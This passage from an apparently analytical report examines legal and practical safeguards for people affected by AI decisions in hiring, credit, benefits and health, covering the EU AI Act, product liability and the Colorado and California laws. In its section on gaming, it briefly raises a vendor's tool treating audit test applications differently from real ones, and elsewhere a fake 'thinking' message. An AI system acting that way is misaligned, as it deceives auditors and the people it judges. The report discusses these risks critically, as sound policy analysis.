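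Oversight may not help the applicant either. A well-trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the ranking could still leave 360 applications unopened. If nobody reads those applications, the company is unlikely to find a reason to stop using the tool.

Deployers can also delete logs before anyone needs them. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it, but a dispute can last much longer. CK was still trying to get an explanation of her credit score more than five years after her first court victory.

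### Who must assess the effect on people's rights

Some deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* places this duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. These public services may include health care, education, housing and social services, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do this assessment, although hiring is on the high-risk list. The GDPR may still require it to do a data protection impact assessment.

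The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it could affect, what harm it could do them and who will oversee the system. It must also set out what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the supervising authority and updates the assessment if it considers that something has changed.

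For a benefits claimant, this means somebody has to consider the risk of wrongful refusals before any occur. But a written assessment would not have revealed Smart Check's possible bias against women, which appeared only when Amsterdam ran the model on new applications.

*Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether these assessments protect vulnerable people, including those who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. An assessment that considers migrants and women separately could overlook migrant women, the group Hans de Zwart worried about in Amsterdam.

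*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum for public bodies, and that national authorities may scrutinise a system more rigorously before a public body uses it. They cannot similarly add to the duties of providers, because the act fully harmonises those duties so that products can circulate across the EU.

### What a refused applicant can ask

Anyone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain it. *Article 86* of the EU AI Act entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help.

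The explanation may be true but of little use. The Lyon company could tell the applicant that the tool ranked candidates by how well they matched the job posting, and that the recruiter read the top 40. She would learn that nobody read her application, but not that the tool had missed her diploma, which the company itself may not know. Article 86 also doesn't give her a right to have a person review the decision. According to Verfassungsblog, the only rights individuals can act on under the AI Act are the right to an explanation and the right to complain to a supervising authority.

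AlgoSoc argues that the new right may have little practical effect, partly because the GDPR already provides a similar one. The new right applies only to high-risk systems, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. One counterargument, in the Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), is that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. This is persuasive for Mobley, who had to sue before he could find out which employers had used the software, but less so for someone with no claim to bring.

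It's also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 because the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it, but the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that the act already lists hiring as a high-risk use. An employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, and could also rely on the exemption for systems already on the market.

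The act gives someone who asks a chatbot about a headache even less. No deployer has made a decision about her, and she has no duties as a deployer because her use is personal. The provider must make sure she knows she is dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50*. People who open ChatGPT already know this, so the notice is more useful to an airline passenger who might mistake a website's chatbot for an employee.

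### Compensation for injuries but not for lost jobs

The AI Act does not give people a right to compensation, so they must rely on liability law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. It treats software as a product, including AI used over the internet, and AI providers as manufacturers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older rules apply to earlier ones.

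Only individuals can claim, so Services Australia could not have used such a law against OpenAI. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. People cannot claim for discrimination or for financial loss alone.

The applicant in Lyon therefore can't claim her lost salary under the directive. A borrower who was refused a loan, a family whose child benefit stopped and an airline passenger who paid too much for a ticket could not claim their losses either. Someone who became clinically depressed after a wrongful refusal would have an injury that the directive covers, but she would also have to show that the software was unsafe. Showing that it performed poorly would not be enough, because the test is whether a product provides the safety that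 the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Health cases fit the directive better. A patient whose sepsis alert fails may suffer the kind of harm the directive covers. The man who ate sodium bromide after using ChatGPT was also physically injured, but the directive does not treat information as a product. In a similar case in the EU, the provider could argue that the complaint was about information, and the claimant could argue that the software that produced it was defective. The provider could not rely on a disclaimer alone, since a warning does not make a defective product safe.

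The directive gives claimants some help with opacity. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

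Once the defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that kind of defect. If the product's complexity still makes it excessively difficult for her to prove the defect or the causal link, she need only show that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Causation can remain a problem even if a court presumes it. Suppose a patient with sepsis has a 20% chance of dying if treated promptly, and each hour of delay multiplies that risk by 1.04. A faulty alert that delays treatment by four hours raises the risk to about 23.4%. Of every 234 patients who die after such a delay, about 200 would have died anyway. The vendor could use these figures to rebut the presumption by arguing that the alert probably did not cause the death. Vendors can also escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with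 the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, as Verfassungsblog explains.

The AI Liability Directive, a separate EU law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped the applicant in Lyon. It would have applied to claims under national law against the providers and users of AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed a causal link if the claimant proved the other parts of her case.

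However, the proposal excluded harm caused by a person's assessment when AI had only given advice, so the company could have argued that its recruiter had made the assessment. According to Verfassungsblog, courts might have closed this gap by applying the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling, in which the court considered how strongly lenders relied on a score.

The Commission saw no prospect of agreement among member states and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. It published the formal notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The applicant can still bring a national discrimination claim, or claim damages if the company broke data protection law, but without the help the proposal would have given her in proving her case.

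### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The state had already delayed the original law's start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

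Colorado's new law no longer requires companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also no longer requires impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the remaining duties as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, also mentions a plain-language explanation, a right to correct data and a duty to keep records for three years.

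An applicant with an unrecognised diploma would probably do better under the new Colorado law than under the EU's, because she could ask for a human review. But Colorado's original law would have required employers to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The new one relies more on applicants to complain, and they see only their own results.

Colorado's law also covers tools that the EU's may miss. It applies to automated technology that materially influences decisions about employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The new wording refers to automated decision-making instead of artificial intelligence, so the law may cover some simple scoring rules. Colorado's law covers insurance decisions generally, but federal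 law could displace it for Medicare Advantage plans, as federal law displaced three of the claims in the Lokken case.

California's privacy agency completed its own rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. The rules cover significant decisions about hiring, lending, housing, education and health care. Businesses that already use the technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Public bodies and most small businesses are exempt.

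The California rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A business avoids them if a person understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. In the hiring example, the recruiter may have met this standard for the 40 applicants she read about, but hardly for the other 360.

Covered employers must notify applicants before using the tool, assess its risks and, on request, explain its logic and how they used its output. In hiring, they must also let applicants opt out unless they offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, or use the tool only to assess ability to do the job and it works for this purpose without unlawfully discriminating. Separate state employment rules require employers to keep data from automated tools for four years.

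The federal government wants to override some state AI laws, and Goodwin lists this effort among the pressures that led Colorado to change course. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

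### Cost, little-used rights and paper compliance

Companies objected to the cost of Colorado's 2024 law, and many in the technology industry feared that it would drive businesses out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Small deployers have the strongest case against the cost, because a 40-hour assessment works out to four hours per hire at a company that hires ten people a year, but about 14 seconds per hire at one that hires 10,000.

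Laws could put most of the work on providers, who can spread the cost across their customers. The EU act does this to some extent, and Article 27 lets a deployer in similar cases reuse an earlier assessment, including the provider's. That saves time, but a small hospital that reused a vendor's assessment could make the same mistake as hospitals that relied on Epic's figures. The EU's simplified technical documentation for companies with fewer than 750 employees helps small providers more than small deployers.

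Rights to an explanation may also do little because few people use them. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 500 of 10,000 applicants because it does not recognise their diplomas, and 1% of applicants ask for an explanation. About five of the 100 who ask will have had this problem. If the employer merely reviews those five applications, the other 495 people stay rejected. But if the employer also gets the vendor to repair the tool, later applicants benefit even if they never ask. One person's complaint can affect many others, as in CK's case, where the ruling now governs what scoring firms across the EU must explain.

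Another objection is that companies can formally meet many of these duties without doing much to protect people. HMRC staff suspended every payment manually, but this gave families little protection. An employer could write an excellent oversight policy and still have a recruiter who opens only 40 of 400 applications.

The best argument for the paperwork is that it becomes evidence if something goes wrong. According to Verfassungsblog, courts can use the AI Act's duties as a benchmark when they decide whether a company was at fault. A breach of mandatory safety rules can also lead a court to presume that a product was defective. This gives medical device vendors a reason to take the paperwork seriously, but employers and lenders have less reason to, because the product liability rules do not cover a lost job or loan.

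### One refusal in three places

The table shows what the applicant would get if the same private employer used the same tool in Lyon, Denver or Los Angeles. It assumes the employer is large enough for California's rules to apply.

| | Lyon | Denver | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duties start | 2 December 2027, but not for older tools without a significant redesign | 1 January 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it | 1 January 2027 |
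| When the law covers a tool | When it is meant for filtering or evaluating applicants | When it materially influences the decision | When it replaces or substantially replaces a human decision |
| What the employer must tell her | That it uses a high-risk system | That it uses an automated tool | That it uses an automated tool, and how to opt out or appeal if she can |
| What she can ask for | An explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision | An explanation, correction of wrong data and a human review | The tool's logic and how the employer used the output |
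| Whether the employer must assess the tool's impact | Not under the AI Act | No | Yes |

She is most likely to get the mistake corrected in Denver, where a person reviewing her application could recognise the diploma. In Los Angeles she could get the same result if the employer chose to offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. In Lyon she would have to persuade the company to look again. A review also has to happen quickly to be much use, because the company may fill the job before she learns why the tool ranked her 200th.

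## Safeguards proposed and tested for each group

When a recruitment tool fails to recognise foreign diplomas, its vendor could fix it, employers using it could look for the fault, and rejected applicants could complain. Laws assign each of them part of this work, but two older ideas about responsibility help decide who should do most of it.

### Who should carry the duty

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost, so as to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. The political philosopher Robert Goodin based responsibility on dependence in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argued that people have a special responsibility towards those whose interests are most vulnerable to their actions, even if they never agreed to take it on.

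The two principles often lead to the same conclusion. HMRC already had access to the payroll records that would have cleared thousands of families, so it could have cheaply avoided suspending their payments, and the families depended on HMRC for that money.

Calabresi's and Goodin's principles assign different responsibilities in the case of the recruitment tool. Suppose 500 employers use it, and each would need 40 hours to find the diploma fault and work around it, while the vendor could repair it in 400 hours. The employers would spend 20,000 hours in total, so Calabresi's principle makes the vendor responsible for the repair. But the applicant depends most directly on the employer, which can open her application regardless of the tool's output. Under Goodin's principle, the employer owes it to her to do so, even if the vendor is responsible for the repair.

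Responsibility for checking is harder to assign when the person at risk is also the one who can most easily check. A person in care can spot a false sentence about suicidal thoughts in seconds, so Calabresi's principle might leave the checking to her. Goodin's principle would not, because she may be ill or afraid to contradict the people who arrange her care. A council could reasonably ask her to read the draft, as long as the council remains responsible for any mistake she misses.

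Stamboliev (2026), in *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI*, is closer to Goodin. She accepts that AI should be accurate, robust, safe and lawful, but thinks these criteria leave out power. She borrows the political theorist Russell Hardin's account of trustworthiness, in which I can trust you if you have reason to treat my interests as part of your own. On this account, AI would be trustworthy only if it demonstrably served the interests of the people it affects, especially vulnerable groups. A transcription tool that saved every social worker an hour a day could still fail this test. Her slides for a later lecture, *Trustworthiness of AI* (2026), contrast users, who want something convenient and cheap, with citizens, who need protection from discrimination.

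One objection to Stamboliev's test is that affected people do not all have the same interests. When Amsterdam corrected its welfare model for nationality, the wrongful flags shifted towards other applicants, and the test doesn't establish whose interests should have come first. It is more useful for identifying whom an evaluation has ignored than for deciding whether a system passes.

### Getting users to check advice

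A simple way to discourage over-reliance is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, so they have something to compare the advice with. Researchers call this a two-step workflow.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites two earlier studies with encouraging results. In one, by Fogliato and colleagues, people who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI. In the other, by Green and Chen, answering first improved the joint performance of person and machine. Less agreement is not always an improvement, because people may be rejecting good advice as well as bad.

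Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, compared the two-step procedure, in which people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, with showing the suggestion immediately. They found no evidence that the two-step procedure reduced over-reliance, and it had no direct effect on reported trust. But the effect of explanations depended on which procedure people followed and how much they knew about the subject, so an explanation that helps under one procedure may not help under the other. Answering first could still work in some cases, but the null result makes it a weak basis for a safety rule.

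Asking for a first answer still helps measure how often wrong advice changes people's minds. Suppose an AI system gives doctors wrong advice in 100 cases and they end up agreeing with it in 50. If they had already made the same mistake in 30 of those, the advice changed their minds in only 20. The hospital could count those 20 cases only if it had recorded the doctors' first answers.

In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people worked through the intermediate steps of a complex task with an AI system. This helped in some situations, such as hard tasks with misleading advice. But the added steps also gave people more chances to make mistakes, and those who made one could go on to reject correct advice.

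In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested adapting an assistant's help to how much the user trusted it. Laypeople answered 30 science questions and doctors diagnosed 30 written cases, both with a simulated assistant. Each person first answered alone, then saw the assistant's advice, made a final choice and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

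Doctors still over-relied on the assistant when they answered first. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then had the assistant give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Depending on the task, the supporting reasons reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13% to 31%, and the opposing reasons reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10% to 23%. Showing explanations every time worked less well, and always showing supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance among laypeople with high trust.

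These results are promising, but the groups were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each condition. Participants also learned the right answer after every case, whereas a doctor may wait days for it and a chatbot user may never learn it. The assistant also relied on people reporting their trust, because the researchers could not infer it accurately from behaviour. A company might adopt only the half of the method that makes sceptical customers more willing to accept its advice. The researchers also tried a message saying that the AI was "thinking" when it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not help, and a company that used it would be deceiving its customers.

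### Audits and incident reports

A recruiter who reviews cases one at a time, however carefully, cannot see that a tool rejects one group more often than another. An independent auditor can look for such patterns, but the findings depend on what the vendor and the deployer hand over.

An auditor who can only submit test applications can see whether a different name changes the score, but not how often real applicants lose out. Measuring that requires records of who applied, how the tool ranked them and which groups they belong to. To check whether the rankings were right, the auditor also needs outcomes. The researchers who tested Epic's sepsis alert at Michigan had scores and outcomes, whereas the journalists in Amsterdam had to rely on the city to run their tests.

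One deployer's records may not be enough to tell whether a gap between groups is due to chance. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups and interviews ten from the first and five from the second. The gap could easily be chance. If 100 employers using the same tool each had these numbers, they would interview 1,000 applicants from the first group and 500 from the second, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The auditor therefore needs data from many of the vendor's customers, which a single employer can't supply.

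Auditors also find it hard to stay independent when the company they audit chooses and pays them. A regulator could appoint the auditor instead, but the audit would still need funding.

Even a good audit may not help a rejected applicant. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a paper on the rights of people affected by algorithms, points out that an applicant cannot use a finding of "3% disparate impact" to contest her own rejection. She would know that the tool has a fault, but not whether the fault affected her.

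Incident reports can reveal faults that no planned test looked for. If each of 500 hospitals sees one strange result a year, none has much reason to suspect the software until somebody collects all 500 reports. Lawsuits are slower and miss many harms. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) therefore recommends studying public databases of reported harms alongside court cases.

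Reports also miss incidents that nobody recognises. For example, nothing alerts a bank when it wrongly refuses a borrower. It would help if deployers also had to report important changes, such as HMRC's removal of the payroll check.

### Human review

Laws and company policies often require a person to approve an AI system's output. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are generally unable to make the corrections the policies expect. He also argued that the policies can make a flawed tool seem legitimate, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the tool is good enough to use. The reviewer may then take the blame for errors that began with the agency or the vendor.

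Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the plan and approve or reject it.

Later evidence mostly supports his first criticism. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, for example, people often followed biased recommendations. HMRC's defence that staff had suspended each payment by hand illustrates his second criticism.

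Human review is still worth keeping for some decisions. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed most of the denials that people appealed, so a second review can change results when the reviewer has a specific objection and perhaps new documents to consider. A clerk who routinely approves hundreds of outputs a day has neither. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) also criticizes research on oversight for concentrating on the professional's judgment instead of examining whether the person subject to the decision can still question it.

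### Explanation, recourse and contestation

An explanation gives someone the reasons for a decision against her. Recourse is a way for her to get a different decision next time by changing something, and contestation lets her challenge the decision already made. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out that recourse and contestation start from opposite assumptions. A borrower seeking recourse accepts that the lender judged her correctly, while one who contests the refusal thinks it may have been wrong.

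A rejected applicant needs different facts to plan his next application than to contest the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of Kenji, who would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he had been white. Both statements are true of the model, but the first only helps him plan, while the second gives him grounds for a complaint. An employer that can choose which explanation to give him has an obvious reason to prefer the first.

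It is less clear what makes a prediction wrong. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 10%, and so refuses 100 applicants whose risk it correctly puts at 12%, although 88 of them would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues would call all 100 refusals "epistemically correct", because they follow from the applicants' data and the lender's chosen risk limit. But they would call 88 of them "normatively incorrect", because the lender's purpose is to lend to people who will repay. An applicant among the 88 cannot prove that she would have repaid by showing that the model worked as intended.

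Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- Some of the applicant's data are wrong, and correcting them would change the decision.
- The model ignored a fact that would overturn the prediction, such as a signed contract for a much better-paid job.
- Another model, with equally good support, makes the opposite prediction about her.

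The third is the most debatable. If a lender had to follow whichever of ten equally good models gave each applicant the most favorable result, it would lend to more people than its cutoff was meant to allow. Disagreement between models is a better reason to have a person review the case than to reverse the decision automatically.

Ordinary explanations seldom provide such evidence. For example, an explanation might show that the applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan, which seems absurd. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, this suggests that the model is wrong about someone with data similar to hers, but not necessarily about her.

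### A survey of 168 legal cases

Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail. The person may get no reason for the decision, or a reason she cannot check. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or face a reviewer with no clear standards. Or she may win, but nothing changes. Laws on explanation deal mainly with the lack of a reason, but Stewart is most concerned with reasons the person cannot check.

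He collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025, about employment, credit and insurance, housing, health care, criminal justice, benefits and online platforms. He counted a case as a success if it ended in a favourable judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
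| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

People with some access succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. The one success without access came when California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits after a public outcry. All six failures with full access were claims against online platforms, where evidence did not help because American law shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

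Good explanations made little difference. Four people received detailed explanations but had no access to evidence, and all four lost.

Stewart does not claim that access caused the successes, and there are strong reasons not to infer it. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. His sample also includes regulators' settlements and formal findings, which are successes by definition, and regulators always had access. At least three of the failures without access were cases against Uber or Lyft that ended because arbitration clauses kept them out of court, so they may not have failed for lack of evidence.

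The classification of cases adds to the uncertainty, because one researcher did all of it and nobody else checked his judgment. When he reclassified 50 cases two weeks later, he gave the same answer about access in 47. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well claimants could argue their cases. The paper also gives the number of resolved cases without access as 11 in one place and 13 in another, though the success rate is below 10% either way.

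The argument for access does not depend on these percentages. Stewart thinks a case should fail because the evidence does not support it, not because the person could not get the evidence. This is reasonable even if many people who now lack access would still lose their cases with it.

### Testing a decision with changed inputs

Stewart proposes that people should be able to change the information in their own application and see what the system does, which he calls counterfactual interrogation. An applicant who is refused would have 30 days to ask for access and could submit up to 50 variations. The company would have to run them on the version of the model that made the decision. The applicant would see the scores and their own percentile ranking, but not the model's code or training data.

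The applicant in Lyon whom a tool ranked 200th out of 400 could use this right by replacing her foreign diploma with its French equivalent and changing nothing else. If she then ranked 30th, she would have evidence that the diploma kept her application out of the 40 that the recruiter read. A statement that the tool measures how well candidates match the job would not give her this evidence.

Under the proposal, she could appeal because the change reversed the result. She could also appeal if a change moved her by more than 15 percentile points, or more than five if she was already near the cutoff. The employer would then have to justify the difference, perhaps by showing that the French course covers something the foreign one does not. A person would therefore still have to judge whether the two diplomas are equivalent.

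Stewart's example shows why this judgment matters. Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Moving her graduation from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71, which strongly suggests that the tool penalises age. Replacing two older technologies on her résumé with newer ones raises it to 0.69, but knowing the newer technologies is a different skill, which an employer may have good reason to want.

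Allowing many tests also produces false alarms. If each harmless change had a 2% chance of crossing one of the thresholds by chance, someone who tested 50 changes would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one apparent fault (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Repeating a suspicious test would help, but it would use up more of the 50 tests.

### Gaming, privacy and help with the tests

Companies object that people could use the tests to manipulate the system. Stewart replies that 50 queries reveal less than 1% of what a typical model does, and that American civil rights groups have long sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords without making the housing market easier to cheat. Stewart's reply answers the fear that someone might copy the whole model, but an applicant needs to learn only one useful trick. Maria now knows which technologies to list on her résumé, whether or not she can use them. An employer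 can test her skills in an interview, but a benefits agency may find it harder to detect a false statement about savings.

For fraud detection, Stewart would let licensed representatives run the tests instead. He also suggests a limit of ten queries a month across all of a person's applications, which is hard to reconcile with 50 queries for each decision. The monthly limit would leave someone who applies for as many jobs as Derek Mobley did with very few tests for each rejection.

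A vendor could also cheat by making its tool treat test applications fairly and real ones as before, much as carmakers have programmed engines to pollute less during emissions tests. Stewart wants regulators to run surprise tests and punish companies that treat test and real applications differently.

Huang and Grote, who propose a similar right, are more concerned about privacy. Someone who asks a model enough questions may be able to reconstruct it or infer sensitive information from its answers. Privacy protections work only if the number of questions is limited, but a limit also makes discrimination harder to find. A model may treat white women and Black men fairly and still reject Black women unfairly, so testers have to try combinations of characteristics. Five characteristics with one alternative each give 31 combinations, which is within Stewart's limit, but six give 63, which exceeds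 it.

People also need to know what to test. The Lyon applicant, for example, may never think to test whether her diploma affected the result. Huang and Grote suggest caseworkers with legal and statistical knowledge, and Stewart suggests standard sets of 10 to 15 tests and publicly funded help. Lawyers need support as well, since Mansi and colleagues note that they may be unable to make sense of raw audit data. Mansi and colleagues also note that doctors need to know how accepting or rejecting AI advice affects their own liability.

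Simple mistakes have an easier remedy. If a bank has recorded the wrong debts for a mortgage applicant, she may need many tests to discover the error. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could instead show her the record and ask whether it is right. It could do this before the decision, when she has not yet lost anything.

### When recourse points to the wrong goal

Ji objects that recourse usually begins after somebody has fixed the target, such as a loan, a job or a university place. A student might learn that a higher mark in mathematics would have got her onto a computing course. This helps her pursue the place, but it doesn't help her decide whether she should still want it when AI is changing junior programmers' work. Ji also worries that AI systems make some futures look realistic and hide others, and that following a bad path does the most harm to people with little money or guidance.

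Recourse can also leave the available options unchallenged. If a lender's model gives higher scores to people who stay at one address, the lender may advise a borrower to stay where she is, even if she could earn more by moving. She would be adapting her life to a rule that nobody has asked the lender to justify.

The objection is strongest for education and careers, where people are still working out what they want. It is weaker for someone who needs a car loan to get to work next month, or a family whose benefit has stopped. They know what they need, and asking them to reconsider their goals would only delay them.

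### Evidence and gaps for each safeguard

| Safeguard | Group served | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the person's own answer first | Individual and professional users | Mixed; Spillner and colleagues found no evidence that it reduces over-reliance | May lead people to reject good advice |
| Help adapted to the user's trust | Individual and professional users | Less over- and under-reliance in small experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason | Needs reported trust, and was tested with immediate feedback |
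| Independent audits | Deployers, and affected people as a group | Outside tests found faults in Epic's sepsis alert and Amsterdam's model | Auditors need records and outcomes; one person's case stays unresolved |
| Incident reporting | Deployers and regulators | Individual cases, but no measured effect on harm | Misses harm that nobody recognises |
| Human review before a decision | Deployers, and affected people in principle | People often follow biased or wrong advice | Can make a poor tool look acceptable |
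| Human review on appeal | Affected people | Insurers reversed most appealed denials | Most people never appeal |
| Explanation | Affected people | No clear link with success in Stewart's cases | The person cannot check whether it is right |
| Recourse | Affected people who want a different decision in future | Well-developed methods, but no trial here of whether people benefit | Accepts the decision, the goal and the options |
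| Access to evidence | Affected people who contest a decision | 101 of 109 resolved cases succeeded with it, 1 of 11 without | Strong selection effects, and some claims have no basis in law |
| Testing with changed inputs | Affected people who contest a decision | A proposal with worked examples and no trial | Gaming, privacy, false alarms and the need for expert help |
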